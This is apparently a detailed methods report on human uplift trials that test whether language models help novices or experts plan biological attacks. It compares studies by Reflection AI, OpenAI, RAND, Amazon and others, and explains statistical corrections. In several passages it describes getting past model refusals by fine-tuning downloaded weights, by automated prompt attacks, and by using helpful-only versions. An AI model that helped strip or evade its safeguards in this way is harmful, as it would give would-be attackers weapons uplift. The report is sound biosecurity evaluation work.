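An outside company recruited people with no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The analysis excluded another person, who did not finish. Aliases hid the models' identities from the participants. Reflection AI does not explain how it decided who got which model, so readers can't be sure the groups were comparable at the start.

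Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus in a laboratory, relying only on the model they were given. Nobody did any laboratory work. A specialist marked each plan against 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria that outside experts had helped develop. These criteria accounted for 80 percent of the score, and the other 20 percent depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order.

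| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Most of the wide gap between the two means comes from one person with Kimi K3, who scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would be about 1.1. Only three of the twenty participants scored any points. Even if all three had used the same model, that would not have been strong evidence of a difference, because chance alone would put all three in the same group about 21 percent of the time. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that one outlier heavily affected it, but still describes it as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

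It also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because, like the classroom exercise, it had no internet-only group. If similar people with a search engine would all have scored zero, the score of 56 may be a sign that Kimi K3 can occasionally take a novice much further than the web can. But if one in ten would have done as well, that score is unremarkable.

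The low scores are some evidence that Beam gives people little advantage over the web, because if almost nobody succeeds with Beam, it can't raise the success rate by much. But a group of only ten may contain no successes even when the true rate is well above zero. Participants also had no web access, whereas a real attacker could use a search engine to check the model's answers and fill the gaps. The trial could have missed successes that depend on having both the model and the web.

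Refusals may have lowered the scores as well. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam declined or redirected 83.3 percent of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 63.0 percent for Kimi K3. The two models were much closer in knowledge, scoring 52 percent (Beam) and 50.5 percent (Kimi K3) on a test of virology troubleshooting, and 61 and 60 percent on the test about dangerous pathogens. If the gap between the groups was not due to chance, it more likely came from the difference in refusals than from a difference in knowledge.

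Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. Thinking Machines states that refusals therefore can't count as a lasting safeguard for an open release, and it fine-tuned variants of its Inkling models to test the problem. Reflection AI does not say that it removed Beam's refusals for the trial, and its safety chapter reports no test of a version retrained to stop refusing. It commissioned automated attacks from Gray Swan, a security company, which succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios. Those attacks used prompts to get around the refusals and left the model's parameters unchanged, whereas someone with a downloaded copy could change them.

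If refusals were active, as seems likely, the trial compared how much two models helped people who could only type requests. That is relevant to someone using Beam through an ordinary chat service. A trial to inform the decision to publish the weights would compare versions of both models without refusals, each used alongside the web, and include an internet-only group to show what either model adds. It would also need far more than ten people in each group, because the two models' knowledge appears to be so similar.

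## Choosing participants: novices, students and experts

None of the twenty people in Reflection AI's trial had a background in science, and seventeen scored zero. When nearly everyone fails, a trial can't show which model helps more. Biology students might have scored high enough for a difference to appear, but the result would have applied to people with more training. Researchers face this trade-off whenever they choose participants, and they have not agreed on who counts as a novice.

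### What counts as a novice

| Study | Least training allowed | Most training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | None | Two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques |
| Gupta and colleagues (Amazon), biological group | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished degree in biology or a related field, or equivalent experience |
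| Gupta and colleagues (Amazon), nuclear group | None | Two courses in nuclear science |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | None | "Little to no" experience of complex biological experiments, by the participants' own account |
| Reflection AI | None | An undergraduate education outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics |

Active Site screened participants by how many weeks they had worked in a laboratory, while Amazon screened them by the courses they had taken. A third-year biology student who had spent a month growing cells would have too much experience for Active Site's trial but could join Amazon's biological group. A computational biologist with a doctorate and no laboratory experience would be within Active Site's limit but far over Amazon's. An English graduate who had not studied science since school could join Active Site's trial but not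 Amazon's biological group.

Each rule suits its study's task. Active Site tested laboratory work, where practice with the equipment matters, and Amazon tested written plans, where knowledge matters more. Neither study's novices represent the general public. In Active Site's trial, 81 percent of participants were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences. Only 18 percent came from the humanities or other fields outside science and technology.

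Amazon's rules also selected different kinds of participants for different weapons. The radiological group needed a course that covered radiation, which far fewer students take than introductory chemistry or biology. The nuclear group had no minimum coursework, because Gupta and colleagues thought that basic nuclear physics teaches little about weapons design and that no course prepares anyone for smuggling. The study found material uplift only in the radiological group. Random assignment makes the comparison within that group fair, but its difference from the other groups could be partly due to who qualified for each, as well as to the information the model could provide.

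The word "novice" also doesn't describe a participant's experience with language models. *LLM Novice Uplift* had 57 participants, and 47 of them had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers describe a range from science undergraduates to expert red-teamers, and some of these biology novices had already worked on evaluating models or writing prompts. That experience could affect how much a model helps them, and a study that records only their background in biology would miss it. Gupta and colleagues asked about experience with both biology and language models, and tried to give each of their groups a similar mix of experience with language models.

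### Who takes part and how hard they try

Active Site advertised for participants around Boston, at universities and community events, on social media and on recruitment platforms. They had to be free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks of the summer, which suits students better than people with full-time jobs. Amazon's team invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable work. Volunteers for a study of weapons planning may be unusually curious about weapons or AI. This doesn't bias the comparison between randomly assigned groups, but the people who never replied might have gained more or less from the model than those who took part.

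Researchers also have to exclude dangerous people. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. This screening removes the people whom participants are supposed to represent, but teaching real attackers would be indefensible. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly because each repetition of the study would expose a new group to hazardous information.

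Most participants have less reason than a real attacker to care whether their plans work, because they get paid either way. Active Site paid by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study. Amazon's team tried to supply a motive through role-play. Participants read a page about an invented attacker's life, radicalisation and aims, then wrote their plans in the first person. This may help people think about an attacker's choices, but it can't make a student care about the outcome as an attacker would.

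Low motivation can bias the measured uplift in either direction. If a model mainly saves effort, a bored participant may use it to finish a task that he would have abandoned with a search engine. A determined attacker would have kept searching, so the trial overstates how much the model would help him. But if getting a good answer from the model takes an hour of checking and asking again, a bored participant will stop too early, and the trial will understate how much the model would help an attacker.

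Paying for success would give people a reason to persist, but it would also give the control group a reason to use a chatbot secretly. Most people who did the written tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift* were staff on hourly pay with no reward for performance, and the researchers cite this as a reason to trust that the control group did not cheat. It also gave participants little reason to keep working on a hard problem. A success bonus is safer when someone can watch the participants. OpenAI, for example, had a proctor observe its experts' screens, though to enforce the rules and protect the model, not because of a bonus.

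Attackers can also work in teams, but Active Site and OpenAI both tested individuals. OpenAI notes that lone attackers have used biological weapons and can be hard to identify, but acknowledges that groups have carried out attacks too. Suppose 10 percent of individuals solve a problem with the internet and 20 percent with a model. If a team of three succeeds whenever at least one member does, and the members work independently, 27 percent of teams would succeed with the internet and 49 percent with a model. The difference more than doubles, from 10 percentage points to 22, while the risk ratio falls slightly, from 2 to 1.8. But a team could show less uplift than individuals if one member already knows what the model would supply.

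RAND recruited 15 teams of three and later added a team with long experience of language models, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The added team's average score was almost double that of the comparable teams, and RAND concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. One extra team is weak evidence for this, but it shows a drawback of using teams. Forty-five people in teams of three produce only 15 results, so one unusual team can have a large influence on the average.

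### The dispute over whom to test

The usual argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, whatever their training. Then 100 million people without specialist training would include 100 potential attackers, while 100,000 specialists would include 0.1 on average. Several developers' thresholds also concern people with only basic training, so a trial of specialists wouldn't show whether a model has crossed those thresholds.

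Which group matters more also depends on how much the model raises each person's chance of success. In this example, raising the specialists' chance from 5 to 20 percent adds 0.015 expected successes. Raising the novices' chance from zero to 0.01 percent adds somewhat less, 0.01, but raising it to 0.1 percent adds far more, 0.1. A trial with a few hundred specialists could easily detect their gain, but a trial with as many novices couldn't distinguish 0.01 percent from 0.1 percent, even though the novices may pose the greater risk.

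One reason to test people with more training is that they may use a model more effectively. Hong and colleagues argue that experts can ask targeted questions, judge the answers and fit good suggestions into their work, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, because specialists already have the foundations.

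If this is right, a model will enable trained people before it enables beginners. A trained person stuck on one step needs only one good answer, while a beginner needs a long series of them and has to notice when one is wrong. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial could therefore release several models that already help specialists. Some past attackers had advanced training. Aum Shinrikyo, the group that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior American biodefence researcher was probably responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. Neither case shows how much a language model would have helped.

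Gupta and colleagues excluded experts, arguing that they could plan an attack unaided and would inflate the measured effect. But if experts can plan an attack unaided, including them would reduce the measured effect. For example, if a model raises novices' success rate from 10 to 30 percent, and experts succeed 90 percent of the time with or without it, the overall rate in a trial with equal numbers of both would rise from 50 to 60 percent. Including the experts would halve the difference and reduce the risk ratio from 3 to 1.2. This is a good reason to analyse experts separately, but not to leave them untested.

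A study could also test the claim that experts could succeed unaided. A doctorate in biology doesn't prepare someone for every stage of an attack, and an expert in one stage may be close to a beginner in another. Gupta and colleagues also argue that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. This is a fair reason for their choice of participants, but it doesn't cover the thresholds that concern well-resourced teams or experts, such as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI's Critical level.

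Their argument for excluding complete beginners has a similar weakness. They expect beginners to fail because the barriers multiply, from reading chemical names to carrying out the work. That may well be true, but a model could lower these barriers by explaining the names and the work in plain language. A small group of complete beginners would show whether it does.

There is little direct evidence on whether biology training increases uplift. Hong and colleagues tested for this in their cell-culture task, where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison, and found no clear sign that the effect of access depended on earlier biology experience (*p* = 0.27). But 84 percent of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the comparison was mostly among beginners.

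Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A researcher two years past her doctorate and a professor who has run a laboratory for twenty years both count as experts, and in a small trial chance could easily put most of the professors in one group. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping people by experience before random assignment, or by using a crossover design, which compares each expert's performance on one task with the model and on a different task of similar difficulty without it. Half the experts start with the model and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. *LLM Novice Uplift* used a version of this design for its ten participants from outside science, who alternated between working with and without models.

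Experts also cost more. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so a five-hour session with 50 of them would cost $25,000 in fees alone. An expert with an unrestricted model might also learn something dangerous. OpenAI's experts worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones. Anthropic has nevertheless since run several trials with PhD biologists.

### OpenAI's experts and students

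OpenAI's study is still useful because it gave both kinds of participants the same tasks. However, its figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, because the standard model in the study was a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run code.

The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use the internet alone, and the rest to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Participants worked alone and had five hours. The median participant took about three hours, and two of the 100 did not finish in time.

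Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five information-finding tasks that covered coming up with an idea, acquiring materials, producing an agent in quantity, preparing it for use, and releasing it. Each task involved a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants did the tasks in random order and did no laboratory work.

A virology specialist scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. The accuracy score depended on whether the answer included the key steps, and the completeness score depended on whether it included the details needed to carry them out. OpenAI also measured innovation, the time taken, and how difficult participants found each task.

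| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Mean gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |

OpenAI found no significant difference in any of the five measures after correcting for the number of comparisons, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster than the control group and rated the tasks about as difficult. The gain in completeness may partly reflect the long, detailed answers that models produce, since someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

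The experts' larger gains in the table may partly reflect the model they used, which answered hazardous questions directly, while the students spent some of their time dealing with refusals. OpenAI's automated check found a refusal or technical error in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'. The students were also less typical than planned, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. To separate the effects of expertise and refusals, researchers would have to give some students the unrestricted model or some experts the standard one.

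The study bears on Amazon's claim that experts could already plan an attack. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as a sign of concern. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, points out that only one of the 25 experts with the internet alone reached that score on the task about preparing an agent for use. Four of the 25 with GPT-4 did. So most of these biologists could not produce a strong answer without a model, and there was room for one to help them.

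The result that Marcus describes as a fourfold increase deserving serious follow-up is weak evidence of an effect. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. Marcus also picked this result from ten comparisons, one for each task in each group of participants.

The scoring rule may have hidden some of the model's help, because people who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh objects that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who fails at a basic step can't go on to the later ones. The rule makes sense for measuring whether a plan would work, but less sense for measuring how much someone learned from a model. Reporting scores both with and without the rule would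 have answered Walsh's objection.

### Correcting for multiple comparisons

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 5 percent. But the more outcomes they test, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by using a stricter limit for each test:

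limit for each test = *α* ÷ *m*

Here *α* is the risk of a false alarm the researchers accept across all the tests, usually 5 percent, and *m* is the number of tests. With five tests, each *p*-value has to be below 1 percent. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, each *p*-value had to be below 0.1 percent.

Such a strict limit makes real effects easy to miss. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores by 0.7 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a fairly large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test would detect it about 79 percent of the time at the 5 percent limit, but only about 23 percent of the time at the 0.1 percent limit.

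OpenAI states in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Marcus argues that this was the right test, because the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and the whole purpose of this study was to find out whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thinks OpenAI unintentionally understated the danger by correcting for comparisons that didn't matter.

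He is right that one question asked in advance needs no correction, and that Bonferroni can be too strict when outcomes are related. They probably were here, because the same people did all five tasks. If five tests always gave the same result, they would amount to one test, and there would be no reason to divide the limit by five. But OpenAI's report treats five measures as outcomes and does not name a main one. With two kinds of participants, that leaves ten possible totals to choose from. Picking the experts' total accuracy after seeing that it rose the most is the kind of choice the correction is meant to guard against.

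The overlap between tasks also weakens another of Marcus's arguments. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coin flips all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Unlike coin flips, these results aren't independent, because if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would probably have done better on every task even if the model was useless.

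The result therefore supports neither "GPT-4 helps experts" nor "GPT-4 is safe". OpenAI acknowledges that its study could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. Even if the experts' gain of 0.88 points had been statistically significant, it would still be unclear whether it was large enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues, for example, call a gain material only if it is at least 10 percent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10 that is 0.9 points, slightly more than the experts gained.

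Most of this dispute would have been avoidable if OpenAI had registered one main outcome for each kind of participant before the study. Marcus recommends repeating the experiment with more experts and a single pre-registered test. Researchers could still correct the other outcomes, and they don't have to use Bonferroni to do it. *LLM Novice Uplift* used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when it compared features of participants' written answers across its sets of biology questions. This procedure ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit, the rank multiplied by *α* and divided by *m*. Researchers find the highest-ranked *p*-value that is within its limit, and count that result and all those ranked before it as significant. In this invented example there are five tasks:

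| Task | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.400 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Only task A passes with Bonferroni, while tasks A to D pass with Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 percent. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for a study meant to find which stages of an attack need closer testing. A false alarm leads to another round of tests, but a missed effect could mean that nobody looks at that stage again.

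## Giving participants the model's full ability

A trial can also find no effect because participants never received the help the model could have given. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of the problems in a task, but refuses some requests and answers 70 percent of them. Novices ask clearly enough to get the right answer 60 percent of the time, and they recognise and use a right answer 80 percent of the time. If each percentage applies only to problems that got through the earlier steps, novices solve about 27 percent of the problems with the model's help. Without refusals they would solve 38 percent, and with perfect prompting as well, 64 percent, although the model's ability is the same in all three cases.

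Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, either by the researchers who set it up or by the participants who use it. Readers who see only the headline result can easily mistake refusals, poor elicitation or an outdated model for a lack of ability. Researchers can check which explanation fits by keeping the conversation logs and running the model on the task without a participant.

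| Possible reason for finding no effect | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model refused | Count refusals in the logs, then send the same requests to a version that doesn't refuse |
| Participants used the model badly | Run the model alone on the same task, or have a skilled user repeat it |
| The model is out of date | Run the newest model alone on the same task |
| The model lacks the ability | See whether it still fails alone, without refusals, with tools and after many attempts |

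### Refusals and safeguards

Developers often protect a public model by training it to refuse hazardous requests and by adding classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. A helpful-only model is a version without the refusal training. Researchers can remove one protection and leave the other, so those who report testing with "safeguards off" need to specify which ones they removed. In Active Site's trial, for example, Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, but those models may still have refused some requests.

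OpenAI's study found a mild gain and RAND's found none. RAND's teams used public models and ran into refusals, while OpenAI's experts used an unrestricted version of GPT-4, which OpenAI suggests may partly explain the different results. But the studies also differed in size, scoring and duration, and RAND tested teams while OpenAI tested individuals, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to refusals.

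If a well-run trial with a helpful-only model finds little uplift, the result also applies to the public version, because adding refusals is unlikely to make the model more dangerous. The result of a trial with the public version applies only to that version with the safeguards it had at the time.

Refusals also make results more variable, because some people get past them and others give up. Suppose a model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for people who get its answers and has no effect for everyone else. If 30 percent of participants get past the refusals, the average gain in the trial will be 6 points. Neither group gained 6 points, and the average would rise if more people learned how to get answers.

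Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon tested its model before release and found uplift for radiological weapons. The company then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. In a follow-up test with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Testing whether protections remove uplift depends heavily on participants' persistence, because a volunteer may stop at the first refusal while an attacker keeps trying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends paying participants so that their motivation is close to that of the persistent people in the threat scenario.

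### Models, tools, training and time

A decision about releasing one model requires a trial of that model alone, because if participants can use several, it is hard to tell which one helped. But real users can switch between models and compare their answers, and a trial with several models measures how much help the market as a whole provides. Such a trial may find more uplift than a trial with one model if some models can help where others can't, or less if participants lose time deciding which of two conflicting answers to believe.

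Tools can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI withheld web browsing and data analysis from its participants for security reasons, and acknowledged that these tools could make GPT-4 noticeably more useful. A model can also act as an agent, working through many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a laboratory robot. Vaccaro and colleagues list several features that might drive uplift, including access to tools, scaffolding (the software that lets a model use them) and the computing power spent on each answer. They ask researchers for theories that predict which features matter most. Without evidence on this, nobody can safely assume that a finding of no uplift from a plain chat window also applies to an agent.

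Poor communication between a person and a model can also limit how much the model helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* identifies the connection between the AI system, the person and the equipment as a likely weak point. Someone who has to describe in words what she sees under a microscope may get worse advice than someone who can send a picture.

OpenAI taught its participants how to get good answers from a language model and which mistakes to avoid. It also gave them time to practise and let them question expert facilitators. Training like this makes participants more like a determined attacker, who could spend weeks learning to use a model.

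A time limit gives participants less time to learn how to use the model, as well as less time to do the task. They may spend most of their first hour with an unfamiliar model learning what it does well. Nearly all of OpenAI's participants finished within the limit, but people who submit an answer early may still have useful questions to ask. An attacker whose plan failed would go back to the model and ask more questions.

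Recruiting and testing people takes so long that the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with experts in AI safety and ethics, said that researchers can't always test frequently updated models with human participants. A quick partial remedy is to run the new model alone on the old tasks. The earlier result probably still applies if the new model scores about the same as its predecessor, but the trial needs repeating if it scores far higher.

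### Typical use and the worst plausible case

Depending on these choices, a study estimates either what an ordinary user would get from a product or what a capable and persistent attacker could get from the model.

| Choice | Typical use | Worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Public | Helpful-only |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Tools | Those in the ordinary product | Any that the attacker could obtain, including agents |
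| Training | Whatever people already know | Enough to use the model well |
| Time | As long as people choose to spend | As long as the attacker could spend |

A developer deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards has to study the worst plausible case, because a trial with the safeguards on can't show what would happen without them. A developer planning to publish a model's parameters needs the same kind of study, since anyone could then remove the refusals. To find out whether finished safeguards work, the developer needs a mixed design, with the safeguards on and skilled, persistent participants. A study of typical use is better for estimating how many extra people would succeed among everyone likely to try, which helps in deciding how much to spend on defences outside the model.

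The main objection to worst-case studies is that researchers can always imagine a worse case. A novice with an expert coach, a helpful-only model and a year to spare doesn't fit the attacker described in most developers' thresholds. Acting on such a study could restrict a model that many people use for legitimate research, with little gain in safety. Studies should therefore give participants the money, time and training that the stated threat assumes.

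Weak prompting is a less reliable barrier to misuse than a lack of laboratory skill. One person can post a good way of using a model and thousands can copy it the same day, but each person has to practice laboratory work to learn it. If a study concludes that a model is safe because its participants prompted it poorly, that conclusion may be wrong within weeks, even if the model never changes.

### Zhang and Knight's study of several models

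In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, mixed the two approaches. Their participants used models with the developers' safeguards, but could choose among several and had far more time than in most earlier studies. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added when Anthropic released it halfway through the study, but only 11 percent of participants used it. Once an hour, people in the model group could also use Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The internet-only group had ordinary web search without AI summaries.

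Of the 57 novices, ten came from outside science. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, some with models and some without. They supplied the answers for six of the eight task sets, so those results depend heavily on how ten people worked. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, usually did one long task each and were randomly assigned to use the models or the internet alone.

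| Task set | Subject | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with short answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Programming for biology, including simulated laboratory robots | 3 | 5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
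| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures and searching databases | 28 | 1.5 hours |

Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence in it every 30 minutes. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last record.

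Novices with models scored higher on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues call them 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the usual range of uncertainty) from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio compares the two groups' odds:

odds ratio = [*p*<sub>M</sub> ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>M</sub>)] ÷ [*p*<sub>C</sub> ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)]

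After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with models, a risk ratio of about 3.5. If the internet-only figure is exactly 5 percent, the confidence interval corresponds to 12 to 27 percent accuracy with models. An odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio more when success is common. If accuracy started at 50 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise it to 81 percent, or only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

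The average also conceals large differences between tasks, as these scores out of 100 show.

| Task | Novices with the internet | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| One ABC-Bench programming task | 16.7 | 77.8 | No baseline |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | No baseline |

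The small difference on Long-Form Virology was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think the models didn't help there because all the participants received the main published paper on the problem. A model may have helped most with finding that paper, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model would help someone starting from nothing. On another ABC-Bench task, both groups scored zero.

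The model group's scores rose over time on most sets, while the internet-only group's hardly changed. A shorter study would therefore have found less uplift on those sets. The internet-only group also does not seem to have been merely slower, since extra hours helped it little.

Expert scores were available for four question sets, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 32.5 and the novices 25.3. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. The extra time can't fully explain the novices' scores, since novices with only the internet had the same limit and scored 5.1 on the virology test. But experts given 90 minutes might have outscored the novices with models.

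Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with models had little difficulty getting hazardous information, but the evidence for this is limited. The figure is the share of participants whose notes, as sorted by a language model, did not mention any trouble with safeguards. The researchers asked participants to note when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating but did not ask about refusals, so some people may have met refusals and not written about them. Exam-style questions may also trigger fewer refusals than an open request for help with a weapon.

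Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better than refusals, though their study did not compare the two. If developers used such answers as a safeguard, researchers could no longer tell from the number of refusals how much of a model's ability its safeguards had kept from trial participants.

### When the model does better alone

On most of the sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices with model assistance. Models alone scored 60.5 on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2 for assisted novices, and 49.2 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 25.3. A participant could have roughly doubled their score on the molecular biology test by pasting each question into a good model and copying its answer.

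OpenAI expected the reverse in 2024. It argued for human participants partly because models often give better information when someone adapts the prompts, corrects mistakes and asks follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues' participants tried to do this. Of those with models, 83.1 percent checked at least some of the output, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. But a novice who distrusts a correct answer can easily replace it with a wrong one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, although deferring may not have caused the higher scores.

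Comparing assisted novices with the best model is somewhat unfair to the novices, because researchers can pick that model after seeing every score, while a novice has to guess which one to trust. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 41.3, and the models' average was 41.1. On Long-Form Virology, assisted novices beat the models' average, but that average reflects refusals as well as ability, because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and each refusal counted as zero.

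Assisted novices outperformed the best model most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 27.8 and the model alone scored 21.1. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. They may be right, but a few participants found the full questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early. Participants also had hours and web access, while each model answered from a single prompt.

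Reading an uplift result therefore takes all three scores that Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish: people alone, the model alone and the two together. From these, a reader can work out how much of the available gain participants obtained:

share obtained = (assisted score − unaided score) ÷ (model's score − unaided score)

Suppose novices score 10 with the internet and 20 with a model that scores 60 alone. They obtained a fifth of the available gain, so learning to use the model better could increase the uplift several times over without any change to the model. If the model alone scores 22, they obtained most of the gain, and a large increase would probably need a better model. A small uplift is much less reassuring in the first case.

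The calculation works only for tasks that the model can finish by itself, such as answering questions or writing a plan. In laboratory work, a model without a robot scores zero because it can't handle the equipment. A person has to do the handling and observing, so it is meaningless to ask whether the model does better alone on the whole task. Participants may still fail to get the model's best advice, as some did in Active Site's trial when they needed help with a design problem.

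Researchers can also measure that loss by testing the model alone on the written parts of the work, such as choosing materials, and then having a skilled technician follow its instructions exactly. If the technician succeeds where novices fail, the advice was good enough, and the novices lacked either the skill to carry it out or the knowledge to ask for it. If the technician fails too, the advice itself is probably at fault. If a model could operate a laboratory robot, it could do more of the work alone, and its score would then be a useful comparison for laboratory work too.

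## Written tests and expert baselines

Testing a model alone is much quicker than recruiting people to use it, so developers rely heavily on written questions that a computer can mark. In model reports published by mid-2025, such tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

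A score of 44 percent means little by itself, so developers compare it with an expert baseline, the score that specialists reach on the same test. Whether a model "beats experts" depends partly on who the experts were, which questions they answered, and how much time and help they had.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built this test, described in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, to measure how well a model can help when laboratory work goes wrong. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what the problem is or what to do next. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research (almost six years on average), and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio left out methods it considered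 too hazardous and dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

SecureBio dropped searchable questions from this test, which lowers the internet-only baseline in uplift studies that use it. This is part of the reason novices with only the internet scored about 5 percent in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. A real project would also involve many problems that a search engine can solve, and a model would help less with those.

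### All-or-nothing marking

Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a person or model has to select every correct statement and no others. This is exact-match scoring:

accuracy = number of questions with exactly the right selection ÷ number of questions

Here is an invented question of the same kind: "A loaf of bread came out of the oven dense and flat. Which of these could have caused it?"

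- A. The yeast was dead.
- B. The oven light was broken.
- C. The dough had too little time to rise.
- D. The kitchen was very cold.
- E. The baker cooled the loaf on a rack.
- F. The dough contained far too much salt.

The correct answer is A, C, D and F.

| Selection | Statements judged correctly | Exact-match score | Changes needed to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, F | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
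| A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
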